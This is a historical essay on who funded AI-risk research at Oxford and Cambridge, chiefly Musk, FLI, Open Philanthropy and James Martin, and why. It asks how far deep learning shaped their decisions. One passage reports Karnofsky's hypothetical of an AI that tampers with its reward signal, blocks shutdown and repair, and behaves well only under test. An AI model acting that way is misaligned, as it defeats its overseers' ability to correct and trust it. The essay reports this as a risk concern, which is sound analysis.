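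On 4 January Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, spoke in a morning session on how and when people might create human-level AI. That afternoon Musk, Bostrom, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in a session on the "intelligence explosion", Good's fifty-year-old idea of runaway self-improvement.

The group photograph also shows Ó hÉigeartaigh and the future leaders of CFI at all four universities. The Leverhulme competition was already open, and the San Juan conference gave them an easy opportunity to discuss a bid, though it is unknown whether they did.

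### What the open letter argued

The Future of Life Institute announced an open letter on 11 January. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) begins by describing some twenty years of work on "intelligent agents", systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them. It credits shared theories, more data and more processing power with "remarkable successes" in separate tasks. Its six examples are translating between languages, answering questions, recognising speech, classifying images, driving vehicles and walking on legs.

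The rest of the argument is mostly economic. Once a system is good enough to sell, even a small improvement can be worth a lot of money, which attracts investment and leads to further improvements, so AI's effect on society will probably grow. The benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty, because everything civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence. The signatories concluded that researchers should try to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable, and that progress in the field made such research timely.

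This reason concerns progress, but the progress the letter describes is broader than deep learning and partly predates its large gains. The letter names neither deep learning nor neural networks. Deep learning had greatly improved two of the six tasks, speech recognition and image classification, but had contributed little to walking robots. The letter also mentions that similar considerations had led to a panel on AI's long-term future in 2008–09, well before the object-recognition result of 2012.

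The letter doesn't mention superintelligence or human extinction, and its economic argument would hold even if human-level AI were impossible. That may be why people with very different views could sign it. The signatories included Yudkowsky as well as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, who wrote the *Nature* review of deep learning later that year.

In *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, a summary of the argument written for FLI's website, Galef (2015) wrote of "rapid progress", but the letter says that research is "progressing steadily". The longer paper on research priorities, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), has the same list of six tasks in almost the same words, so it adds no independent evidence of what prompted the initiative.

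### Musk's own reasons

Musk announced his pledge on 15 January. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted him as saying that leading AI researchers thought AI safety was important and that he agreed with them. In July the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* likewise said that the researchers' widespread agreement had prompted him to start the programme.

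That can explain why he gave the money in January, but not why he was worried. He had signed the letter and had been warning about AI for months. He was already an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to its *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015).

In June 2014 Musk told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious. Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, reported that he wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on" and was not looking for a return. Musk also spoke of scary outcomes like those in the *Terminator* films. Fortune (2017) wrote that this worry had driven him to invest in DeepMind. If so, he was worried before he had seen the company from the inside. But he made the CNBC remarks after Google had bought DeepMind, so he may have been attributing an old investment to a newer concern.

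In August Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* quoted him: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." He cited no recent advance in AI. Fortune's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014) reported a still stronger warning from him in October.

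Musk made his clearest statement about AI progress in November, in a comment on the website Edge that soon disappeared. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* reproduced it. Musk wrote that AI was progressing "incredibly fast", and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast. He expected a risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. In a longer copy in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, he also wrote that the leading companies had taken great steps to ensure safety. He said they recognised the danger but believed they could control digital superintelligences and keep bad ones from escaping into the internet.

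DeepMind's best-known published work at the time was its Atari program, which used deep learning, so the comment is the best evidence that deep learning influenced Musk. But he specified in November that he was not talking about "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for a single kind of task, while the examples in the open letter he cited in January were all narrow. He may have thought that a method that could learn several different games was a step towards something more general, or he may have known of unpublished work.

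### The grants competition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened its competition on 22 January, a week after Musk's announcement. Its call, the *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), begins with the success of AI research and repeats the letter's claim that this success made work on safety timely. It then warns that creating human-level or superhuman AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last.

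Leverhulme applicants could propose almost any subject, but FLI applicants had to propose work on making AI more robust or beneficial, and projects to make AI more capable were ineligible. FLI gave priority to research that would remain useful if AI came to greatly surpass its current abilities. It expected roughly half of the money to go to computer science, 20 per cent to policy, 15 per cent to law, ethics and economics, and 15 per cent to education.

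Both funders favoured research that others would neglect. FLI told applicants that projects suited to its grants would generally be too long-term, speculative or non-commercial for the main US science agencies or for corporate research.

Applicants for a project grant first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words by 1 March, while applicants for a centre grant sent up to 1,000 words. A panel then invited some of them to submit full proposals by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these, and a panel of scientists ranked them. FLI announced the winners on 1 July, less than six months after the call, whereas the Leverhulme Trust took almost a year.

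Of nearly 300 applicants, 37 won grants. The Future of Life Institute put the total at about $7 million when it announced the awards. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later listed $6.5 million for the same number of recipients, without explaining the difference.

Only two of the 37 published summaries are mainly about deep learning. Fuxin Li proposed to study why image-recognition networks fail when someone changes a picture so slightly that no person would notice. He wanted to estimate how far to trust each prediction, so that a mistaken prediction would not lead a robot to move dangerously. Kaj Sotala planned to find out whether deep learning could teach a machine moral concepts.

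Some winners doubted that current techniques would matter much. Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote in his summary that superintelligent systems were probably many years away and would have different architectures from those of 2015. Selman wrote in his summary that there was a general consensus that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades, though in his technical abstract he limited this to "a range of cognitive tasks". FLI funded both, so the awards do not reveal a settled view about deep learning or timing.

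### Open Philanthropy's contribution

The Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 to Musk's funding for the programme and later made grants to FHI itself. It had sent a staff member to Puerto Rico and followed the competition closely to see whether good proposals would go unfunded.

Open Philanthropy explained its grant far more fully than the Leverhulme Trust or Musk explained theirs. In March 2015 it had made AI risk a priority. It thought AI might plausibly match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks this century, which could bring great benefits but also misuse or catastrophic accidents. It also valued the competition because it was the first formal one in the field, and it did not want rejection to discourage talented academics from working on safety.

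These reasons mainly concern the cause's importance, but Open Philanthropy's page refers readers to a longer report, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. That report cites many researchers' view that there has been "substantial progress in machine learning in recent years". Progress was therefore part of the background to Open Philanthropy's choice of cause, although Open Philanthropy did not mention it when explaining this grant.

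FLI could spend at most $6 million of Musk's gift in this round, at an even rate of $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project costing $100,000 would therefore leave $100,000 unused in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy's grant did not have this restriction, which made the extra money more useful. Open Philanthropy's staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

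Open Philanthropy had some influence over the selection. Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round; ten advanced and four eventually won grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017).

Its staff acknowledged that they had found significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI's estimate had implied, and that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. One possible reason is that finalists were told proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. The shortage of deep learning projects may therefore have had more to do with the size of the grants than with FLI's preferences.

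In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without its money. Six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. By FLI's count, researchers across the programme had by then produced 43 peer-reviewed papers.

### The Strategic AI Research Centre

Bostrom was the principal investigator for the joint centre, which won the only centre grant, for the maximum amount FLI had offered. The award was about a fifth of the total announced in July, roughly the share FLI had expected to spend on all policy research.

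FLI had asked for centres that would study AI policy, partly by forecasting how AI would develop under different rules. It suggested comparing policies by, for example, whether anyone could check that companies complied and whether a rule would hold back useful technology. The applicants proposed to develop policies for governments and industry. Their summary, reprinted in Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016), uses nuclear fission as an example of a technology that people built before they had a policy for it. The applicants argued that safety strategies might take decades to put in place, so work on them had to start before superintelligence became feasible.

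This argument depends on how long preparation takes and how bad a failure would be. It includes no recent result in machine learning, and it would have been just as strong in 2010 for anyone who expected superintelligence around mid-century. The call invited applicants to build on the field's recent success, but the British applicants made little use of that success in their public summary.

In the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), Bostrom said that there had been much talk about the future of AI and that Musk had "decided to actually do something about it". The university linked FHI's growth to *Superintelligence*, which Musk and Bill Gates had endorsed, and said the grant would make FHI the largest institute in its field. These statements come from the grant's recipients, who credited a book and a donor and did not mention deep learning.

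The winners had close ties to the programme. CSER had helped to organise the conference that preceded the gift, and Musk advised CSER. Daniel Dewey, a former FHI researcher, helped FLI to run the competition. Such ties were hard to avoid in such a small field, and nothing suggests that Dewey influenced this award. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the panel's final meeting in June and thought its recommendations reflected the quality of the proposals, though Open Philanthropy was not a disinterested judge because it had contributed to the programme.

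The grant was worth about £1 million over three years, or about £333,000 a year, enough for six to seven posts at £50,000 each before overheads. There is no known published account of how FHI and CSER divided the money. Oxford probably received the larger share, since nearly all the people and projects that Kumar listed belonged to FHI or worked with it. In December 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh announced that CSER would recruit a postdoc in AI policy the following spring, a post that Cambridge's share may have funded.

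It is also unclear whom the centre hired, and Kumar did not specify whose salaries the grant paid. Toby Ord, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who appear in Kumar's account, were at FHI before the award. Others included Carrick Flynn, Niel Bowerman, Peter McIntyre and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale.

The early work ranged from policy to technical safety. In April 2016 Bostrom published a paper on the strategic effects of openness in AI development, which covered races between developers and the difference between having one dominant power and having several. Ord drafted a study of lessons from the atomic bomb, including lessons about secrecy and the responsibilities of scientists. Armstrong and his colleagues wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents*, on how to let a person interrupt a learning program without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Kumar reported that hundreds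 of news articles covered the paper.

Researchers also held two workshops, one on controlling advanced AI and one on responsible policy. In unpublished work, Ord found that rational competitors might have strong incentives to avoid a reckless race to build AI. This finding is reassuring only if real competitors are rational in the sense used in his model.

The only ongoing project listed for Cambridge was the effort to set up CFI, which Kumar expected to extend the joint centre's work over the coming decade. The joint centre, which Musk had helped to fund, was thus presenting Leverhulme's much larger grant as part of its own progress.

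Flynn and Dafoe's plan for a research group on the global politics of AI had the most lasting result. It grew into the Governance of AI Program, or GovAI, which Bostrom and Dafoe directed together. GovAI's researchers studied technical trends, the interests of governments and companies, and possible ways to govern advanced AI. In March 2018 they published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, on China's national AI strategy.

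The applicants had promised policies for governments to enact, but producing them took longer than their summary implied. Jade Leung, a GovAI researcher, said in 2018 that the team did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". She thought more basic analysis had to come first. Three years was a short time to found a field, and the grant established a group that could continue the work.

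### How far deep learning moved Musk

FLI wrote the call for proposals, so its opening argument directly shows only how FLI wanted to justify the programme. Musk's January statement relied on the authority of researchers, while his deleted November comment drew on what he had seen of DeepMind. The comment is more revealing because he was not announcing a gift or promoting a programme when he made it.

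The order of events suggests that deep learning made an existing worry more urgent. Dataconomy quoted another line from the November comment, in which Musk said he had "never raised this issue until recent months". His public warnings began in June 2014, some months after DeepMind published its Atari paper and Google bought the company. *Superintelligence* may have strengthened his concern, but he spoke to CNBC two months before he recommended the book. He could still have read a draft or heard similar arguments from Tallinn and others.

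Deep learning may also have influenced Musk through the people who signed the letter. By 2015 Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were among the most prominent researchers in AI, largely because their methods had started to work so well. Their names made it easier to say that leading researchers took safety seriously. But Russell and several other signatories did not owe their standing to deep learning, so Musk might have found the list nearly as persuasive without those three.

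Musk might well have worried about superintelligence even without the advances of 2012 to 2014, but he would have had less reason to expect danger within five or ten years. He would probably have given later or less. His own words provide stronger evidence of deep learning's influence than those of any other funder of Britain's centres in 2015, although the joint centre he helped to fund had asked for money on other grounds.

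## The Future of Humanity Institute and its funders, 2005 to 2024

FHI had been running for ten years when it received Musk's money, and its first funder had not been thinking mainly about AI. FHI made AI a main subject between 2009 and 2011, before deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition. But most of its money for AI came after the breakthrough, and its largest funder cited progress in deep learning as one reason for making AI a priority.

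### James Martin's gift

In 2005 James Martin, who had made his money in information technology, gave the University of Oxford over £70 million, its largest gift up to that time. The journalist Tom Ough described in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) how a small part of it came to Bostrom, then a junior philosopher at Oxford. Bostrom heard from a colleague, Julian Savulescu, that Martin planned to pay for research on the future, and took his own ideas to the university's fundraising office. FHI's staff liked to tell a story in which the university seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donors' dinner and Martin was captivated. But Bostrom can't remember which dinner happened when, and says there was no single turning point.

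The seed grant paid for a few people for three years. Sandberg put the total, with extensions, at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or about £186,000 a year. The total was less than 2 per cent of what Martin gave Oxford.

Sandberg recalled that Martin saw the present century as a "make or break century" with many connected challenges. Martin took a special interest in FHI's research and spoke up for it when he visited Oxford. The school that managed his gift, now the Oxford Martin School, expected FHI to look for long-term problems that cut across many fields, while its other institutes studied more specific ones. By this account, Martin gave the money because he thought the future in general was important, and AI was at most one part of that. Sandberg was a recipient writing almost twenty years later, but his account fits Martin's decision to pay for a whole school of institutes on different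 subjects. Deep learning cannot have prompted the gift, because its striking results came seven years later.

### Three researchers and a project on human enhancement

In its first years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Members of the philosophy faculty sat on the hiring panels, so candidates had to make sense to ordinary academics. Sandberg, one of the three, remembered explaining neuroscience to his interviewers and mentioning that he could design websites.

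The European Union funded FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008. It examined the ethics of using technology to improve human beings, and the Oxford team covered the improvement of mental abilities. Bostrom was already interested in the subject, but Sandberg wrote that the staff tried to produce what the funder required while protecting some time for the questions they cared about most.

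Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI's researchers produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. Sandberg thought some of this work did more to satisfy grants than to advance the institute's purpose. He cited an online commenter from the period who blamed FHI's lack of focus on its lack of unrestricted money. The commenter wrote, "We have to chase academic funding pots," and worried that private donors might then hold the less relevant work against FHI.

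AI was one of several subjects the institute studied in these years. In 2007 FHI held a workshop on copying a human brain into a computer, and the following year it published a technical plan for doing so. It also held a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008, at which Yudkowsky spoke. Bostrom co-edited a book on these risks, which covered asteroids, nuclear war and advanced nanotechnology as well as AI.

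### The turn to AI

By 2010 FHI was winding down its work on enhancement. Other academics were still interested, but Sandberg and his colleagues had come to think that enhancement would matter less over the coming years than AI and global catastrophic risks. They had long discussed the danger from AI, and Bostrom had described his paperclip machine in 2003, but they had not yet made that danger a core part of their academic research.

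Sandberg traced the change to a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009. One chapter was about AI, and Bostrom found the risks from machines that could improve themselves "much deeper and wider" than he had expected. The chapter grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. FHI circulated an early manuscript in January 2011 at its first conference devoted to AI, where Demis Hassabis spoke for his new company, DeepMind. FHI then hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

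Ough's magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* gives a different impression. Ough wrote that an "AI winter", a period of little progress in the field, was easing by the early 2010s, and that FHI's staff, particularly Bostrom, began to spend more time on the risks and opportunities that might come from "the era's advances in technology". In this version, Bostrom started his book only after that. The matching sentence in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* has "machine learning" instead of "technology", which makes the supposed cause more specific.

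The dates support Sandberg. When the image-recognition result came in autumn 2012, Bostrom had been writing for about three years, the conference with Hassabis had taken place more than a year and a half earlier, and Armstrong was already at work. Of these steps, only Dewey's appointment in 2012 could conceivably have come after the result. FHI held a second AI conference that December, but Sandberg cites a copy of its website from August, so planning had begun before the result.

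Ough may still be right about the mood of the period. Deep learning had begun to improve speech recognition in 2011, and Hassabis and his partners had founded DeepMind the year before. People who met them at the conference could see that ambitious AI research was attracting talent again. This could have encouraged FHI to go further with AI, but it cannot explain why Bostrom's chapter outgrew its book from 2009. Sandberg also wrote from memory, and as Bostrom's colleague he might have wanted to present the turn as foresight. But the January 2011 manuscript supports his account, because Bostrom must have done much of the thinking before then.

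FHI's funding also grew as it turned to AI. In 2011 it secured a second large grant from the Martin School, worth £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, and a further £225,000 from a private donor whom Sandberg does not name. The Martin School grant alone came to £400,000 a year, more than twice the earlier rate. Its stated mission was to study "long-range technological change" and how future technologies might transform society. This covered AI, though the statement did not name it or cite any recent advance as a reason. The grant's best-known result was Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47 per cent of jobs might be at risk from automation, which Sandberg called widely cited and misunderstood.

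Deep learning probably mattered more after the turn. In September 2013 FHI hosted a conference in Oxford at which Stuart Russell gave the keynote address, and its researchers later began to publish at AI conferences. Sandberg explained that many people who built AI systems had doubted that AI safety involved any real science. FHI would have had to persuade them anyway, but their success in building AI made it more important to do so.

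### New money after *Superintelligence*

FHI's work on AI did not immediately attract funding for AI research. From 2013 to 2016, as deep learning was spreading through computer science, the insurer Amlin paid FHI £900,000 to study a risk in the insurance industry, where companies rely on the same few computer models to estimate losses from storms and earthquakes. If a widely used model is wrong, many insurers will make the same mistake at once, much as banks did before the financial crisis of 2007–08. FHI and Amlin devised a way to score this risk. Sandberg called the research useful but not a natural fit, and FHI later handed it to another collaboration.

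Sandberg said that FHI's funding began to grow substantially with the success of *Superintelligence* in 2014. He attributed 60 per cent of its income between 2005 and 2016 to the Martin School, 20 per cent to Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors. Since these shares add up to 100 per cent, they must leave out the European Union's grant and the large awards of 2015, but they still indicate how little of FHI's regular income had come from funders devoted to AI.

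One private donor, the technology investor Alexander Tamas, did pay for AI research. The Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety came before the Strategic AI Research Centre that FHI shared with CSER. The amount and exact date of his gift do not appear to be public. It was smaller than Amlin's contract if Sandberg included it in his total of £760,000 for gifts from private individuals before 2016. Tamas may also have been the unnamed donor of £225,000, though nothing confirms it. His reasons do not appear to be public either, so it is unclear whether he was responding to deep learning, to Bostrom's arguments or to something else.

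By Sandberg's count, FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from FLI in 2015. That figure seems to include the whole $1.5 million for the joint centre. The same year, the European Research Council awarded Bostrom about €2 million for the project "Uncertainty and Precaution". The Council is a European Union body that funds research on subjects applicants choose.

Bostrom's project sought a better way to make decisions when people know very little about the possible results. The precautionary principle, a common approach, advises against doing anything whose serious harms cannot be ruled out. It offers little guidance when holding back could also be dangerous, for instance if the forbidden technology would have prevented a pandemic. The problem arises with any powerful new technology, including AI, so the Council was not necessarily responding to progress in machine learning when it made the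 award. Still, the award shows that a conventional funder would sometimes support this kind of work, although the Council had turned down CSER's proposal for a science of existential risk.

### Why Open Philanthropy made AI a priority

Open Philanthropy later became FHI's most important funder. It had added money to Musk's programme in 2015, and in May 2016 it published a long explanation of why it planned to do much more about AI. Its head, Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, started from his own term, "transformative AI", by which he meant AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

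A machine could meet this definition by doing all the work of human scientists in developing some revolutionary technology. It could also do so by performing the jobs that accounted for most full-time employment in 2016, at a similar cost to employing people, or by transforming surveillance or warfare. The term therefore covers more than human-level AI, because a system that was excellent at science and poor at everything else could still be transformative.

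Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more. He was only moderately confident in that figure, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would yield an estimate of at least 1 per cent. He began with surveys of researchers, which he found to be weak evidence. He thought the most useful was by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, both members of FHI. Its respondents gave a 10 per cent chance that a machine would be able to do most human professions by 2024 or by 2034, depending on the kind of average used. Karnofsky suspected that most people had answered off the top of their heads, and that the surveys attracted enthusiasts. Relying on a survey by FHI's own director to justify funding FHI would have been awkward, but Karnofsky gave much more weight to other evidence.

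This evidence concerned how progress in AI happens. Many people assume that each human ability, such as reading a scientific paper or designing an experiment, will need its own specialised invention. If so, a machine with most of our abilities is probably a long way off. Others think a few general methods could work across a very wide range of tasks, in which case progress could be much faster. Karnofsky thought most of the history of AI fitted the first view, but that deep learning was some evidence for the second.

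He supported this with several results:

- In the yearly ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. The best program's error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2015, against 5.1 per cent for a trained person. The 2012 breakthrough improved on the previous year by 9.4 percentage points, when about 3 points was typical.
- On a standard test of transcribing telephone calls, errors fell from about 24 to 16 per cent in 2011, when researchers adopted deep networks, and to about 8 per cent by 2015.
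- AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, though Karnofsky noted that people disagreed about how surprising this was, given the computing power and money behind it.
- Researchers were using similar methods to play dozens of video games, describe pictures and translate phrases, usually without reaching human performance.

Karnofsky was trying to identify the advances that should change an informed person's forecast, which is a harder test than showing that a field is exciting. He left out self-driving cars, which both Ghahramani and Hawking had mentioned when they spoke for CFI, and Watson, the IBM program that had won a television quiz. His advisers thought these had impressed the public more than they had surprised researchers.

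Karnofsky's argument depends mostly on the last result in his list. A program that recognises photographs better than people do might lead no further, but a method that also works on speech, games and language is more likely to be general. He thought it a "live possibility" that deep learning, with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough for transformative AI.

He then asked what remained to be solved. Three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, listed "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that machines could not do. They discussed with three other researchers how each might be solved. The list did not seem especially long, it seemed that further work on deep learning might solve many of the problems, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Their combined views suggested a chance of 10 per cent or more within twenty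 years.

This is the weakest part of the case for anyone outside the discussions. Karnofsky's advisers were his friends, were early in their careers and worked on the methods they were judging. They may have understood deep learning unusually well and also overrated it. He admitted all this and that the group might have overlooked important problems. He did not expect his post alone to persuade a sceptical reader. His staff also sought out critics. They asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers and had 25, which turned up fewer strong sceptics than expected, although a few people who were probably sceptical declined to talk.

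### From a forecast to a reason for giving

A 10 per cent chance of a great change was not enough by itself to justify giving money to FHI. Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, judged every cause by how important it was, how neglected it was, and how likely money was to help. Karnofsky applied these three tests in a second post.

He considered AI important because he feared both misuse and accidents. His example of an accident began with DeepMind's Atari program, which was rewarded with its game score. A descendant that learned much better and acted in the real world might find that it could tamper with the device that reported its score, and that it had to prevent people from switching it off or repairing it. It would then be doing what its designers had rewarded but not what they wanted. It might also behave well in every test, because it could discover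 the trick only once it knew enough about the world.

Karnofsky judged risks from advanced AI to be a neglected subject because few people in the large and growing field of AI worked on them. He named Bostrom's work at FHI as one existing effort. Musk was by then concentrating on OpenAI, the research company he had helped to start, and Karnofsky saw room for a donor who would support the field steadily for many years.

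Karnofsky's main doubt had long been whether money could help. If transformative AI was a century away, it would probably use methods so different from current ones that safety work done in 2016 would be wasted. Owen Cotton-Barratt had predicted such a change of methods in his successful application to FLI. A real chance of transformative AI within twenty years weakened this objection, because the methods had less time to change completely. Progress in deep learning therefore made Karnofsky think that safety work could be more useful, as well as more urgent.

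Karnofsky also said that if he had forecast a negligible chance within twenty years, he would still have thought AI important enough to work on, but would not have given it such a high priority that year. He gave a reason based on progress in the sense used for the Leverhulme grant, and estimated how much depended on it.

Karnofsky's own change of mind had a different main cause. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that he had heard the argument about AI risk from supporters of MIRI in 2007. He was intrigued, but hardly any AI experts endorsed it, and he took this as a sign that they had a strong counterargument. He thought it might be the distinction between tools and agents. A tool, like a route planner, shows people the options and leaves the decision to them, while an agent acts to achieve a goal. He thought future AI could well be more like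 a tool, and therefore much safer.

When *Superintelligence* appeared, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, Russell agreed that there was a real problem. The published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky, and nobody used his own argument about tools. He concluded that most researchers had never considered the matter carefully, and the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 strengthened this view.

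Karnofsky listed deep learning among the less important factors. Deep learning seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answers, which he had counted on people being able to check. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, also made it look easier to build an agent than a tool. Both points concern the kind of machine researchers were likely to build, rather than the speed of progress.

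Therefore, it was mainly a book and the response to it that convinced Karnofsky of the danger, and partly deep learning that convinced him of the urgency. Bostrom wrote the book at FHI, and Martin's money had paid for much of the time he spent on it. Martin gave the money without any thought of deep learning, but it helped to bring in the funder who wrote most about deep learning. Recent successes in deep learning may also have contributed to the response to the book, if they made AI researchers readier to discuss where their field was going. Karnofsky did not say so, and the response surprised him at the time.

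### The grants of 2017 and 2018

Open Philanthropy made its first direct grant to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2016. According to FHI, the grant was £88,922 to hire Piers Millett to lead research on biosecurity, the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave another £1,620,452, then worth almost $2 million, which FHI could use as it wished.

Open Philanthropy (2017) reported that FHI was spending about £1 million a year and had only £327,000 in unrestricted reserves, because most of its income came from academic grants for particular projects. FHI planned to put £1 million of Open Philanthropy's grant into the reserves and spend the rest on junior staff. It could then offer someone a job before it knew whether a grant application had succeeded, or keep a researcher on between grants. FHI had complained since its first years that its funding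 lacked this flexibility.

The published case for the grant is mostly about Bostrom and his colleagues. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, thought *Superintelligence* was the best strategic analysis yet of the risks from advanced AI. He also praised the breadth of FHI's researchers, their commitment to effective altruism and their work with DeepMind. He had co-written an FHI report in 2014, so he knew the institute well but was not a detached judge. The grant page relies on the general case for AI that Karnofsky had already published, which included an argument from recent advances in AI that the page does not repeat.

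Open Philanthropy also stated its doubts about FHI. It thought that much of the institute's best work was Bostrom's own, which already had funding. It also thought that he gave junior researchers little guidance, so extra money might achieve less and less as the institute grew. Its other concerns were that FHI had little experience of policy and limited expertise in machine learning and biotechnology.

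Despite these doubts, Open Philanthropy recommended a far larger award in July 2018, of up to £13.3 million over three years, which FHI announced in October. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called it the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. If paid in full, the award would have given FHI about £4.4 million a year, more than four times both its whole annual budget in early 2017 and the most that CFI could receive from Leverhulme in a year.

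FHI could count on only £6 million from the start. It explained that the rest depended on whether it managed to hire people. Open Philanthropy listed the largest purposes as a training programme led by Cotton-Barratt, research on biosecurity and the Governance of AI Program. The grant was also for "macrostrategy", FHI's word for working out which present decisions matter most to humanity's long-term future. AI was one of several purposes, and the brief grant page gives no new reason for supporting it, although AlphaGo had made the field famous in the meantime.

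Smaller grants followed the same pattern. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied much of the money Open Philanthropy recommended, reported a gift of £323,646 for Allan Dafoe's research at FHI on the global politics of AI. In February 2020, $939,263 went to new doctoral posts, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2020). Open Philanthropy (2020) recorded another $1.6 million that May for research scholars, and Open Philanthropy later listed $3.1 million more for them under 2021. It also gave $400,000 for administration through an outside charity. With the sums committed in 2017 and 2018, these grants come to nearly $21 million, not all of which FHI managed to spend.

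### From four people to forty

At its largest, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, about ten times as many as in its first years, plus interns and visitors. Sandberg remembered desks in every possible space and meetings with standing room only. The Governance of AI Program, which Dafoe came to Oxford to set up in 2017, became the largest team.

AI accounts for only part of this growth, and the 40 people included a good many biologists and philosophers. FHI also had a biosafety team, a group studying how to compare populations of different sizes, and the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to explore a wide range of subjects. Its doctoral scholarships went to students of law, medicine and zoology as well as computer science.

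FHI's budget grew after *Superintelligence* was published. GiveWell put it at about $1 million a year, or some £650,000, in August 2015, and by early 2017 it was £1 million. Musk, the European Research Council and Leverhulme had all awarded FHI money by then. The budget grew fastest after Open Philanthropy's large award in 2018, which let FHI hire many people quickly.

FHI had also become larger than the philosophy faculty that housed it, according to Ough, and most of its staff were not philosophers. It had needed little from the faculty's administrators when it had four people, but its forty staff needed contracts, visas, travel approvals and accounts, and new grants kept arriving.

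### The freeze and the closure

In late 2020 FHI lost permission to hire or raise money. Sandberg blamed the Faculty of Philosophy for the freeze, while Ough attributed the hiring ban to the university. Some exceptions were later negotiated. Much of the 2018 award depended on new appointments, so the freeze also kept FHI from using money that a funder had already set aside for it. Sandberg wrote that a large part of the award went unspent, and also blamed the faculty's limited capacity to handle appointments.

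FHI's staff believed the restrictions were meant to stifle them. Sandberg described a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His colleagues had invented a unit of administrative effort, the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It had taken that many to get one small grant paid into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it.

Some of the delays had practical effects. In 2020 Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, led a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19. He wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a second wave, and a donor offered to pay. But he needed to hire software engineers from outside, and the university's procedures made it too difficult to accept the money, so the extension never happened. In 2021 the Governance of AI Program left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg attributed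 the move to the faculty's restrictions.

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the conflict arose because the faculty wanted papers in prestigious journals that other academics would cite, while FHI wanted ideas that might improve the world. Bostrom said the faculty expected to appoint one specialist in ancient philosophy and replace that person forty years later, while he wanted to be able to change direction quickly. As FHI came to rely on unrestricted gifts, it had less need to publish what the faculty respected.

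The critics included people who admired FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there before he ran CSER, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". University officials complained that FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the official email system and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a telephone card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty paid the monthly bills. None of this was serious, but a small administrative office might well lose patience with repeated lapses.

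Cotton-Barratt, who ran the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with his staff and put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Open Philanthropy had already noted in 2017 that Bostrom gave junior researchers little guidance. Someone passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought it was well meant but had set FHI back with the administration by about a year.

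FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more independence. Staff told Ough that this went down badly. A university has reason to resist a donor who tries to change how it runs its departments.

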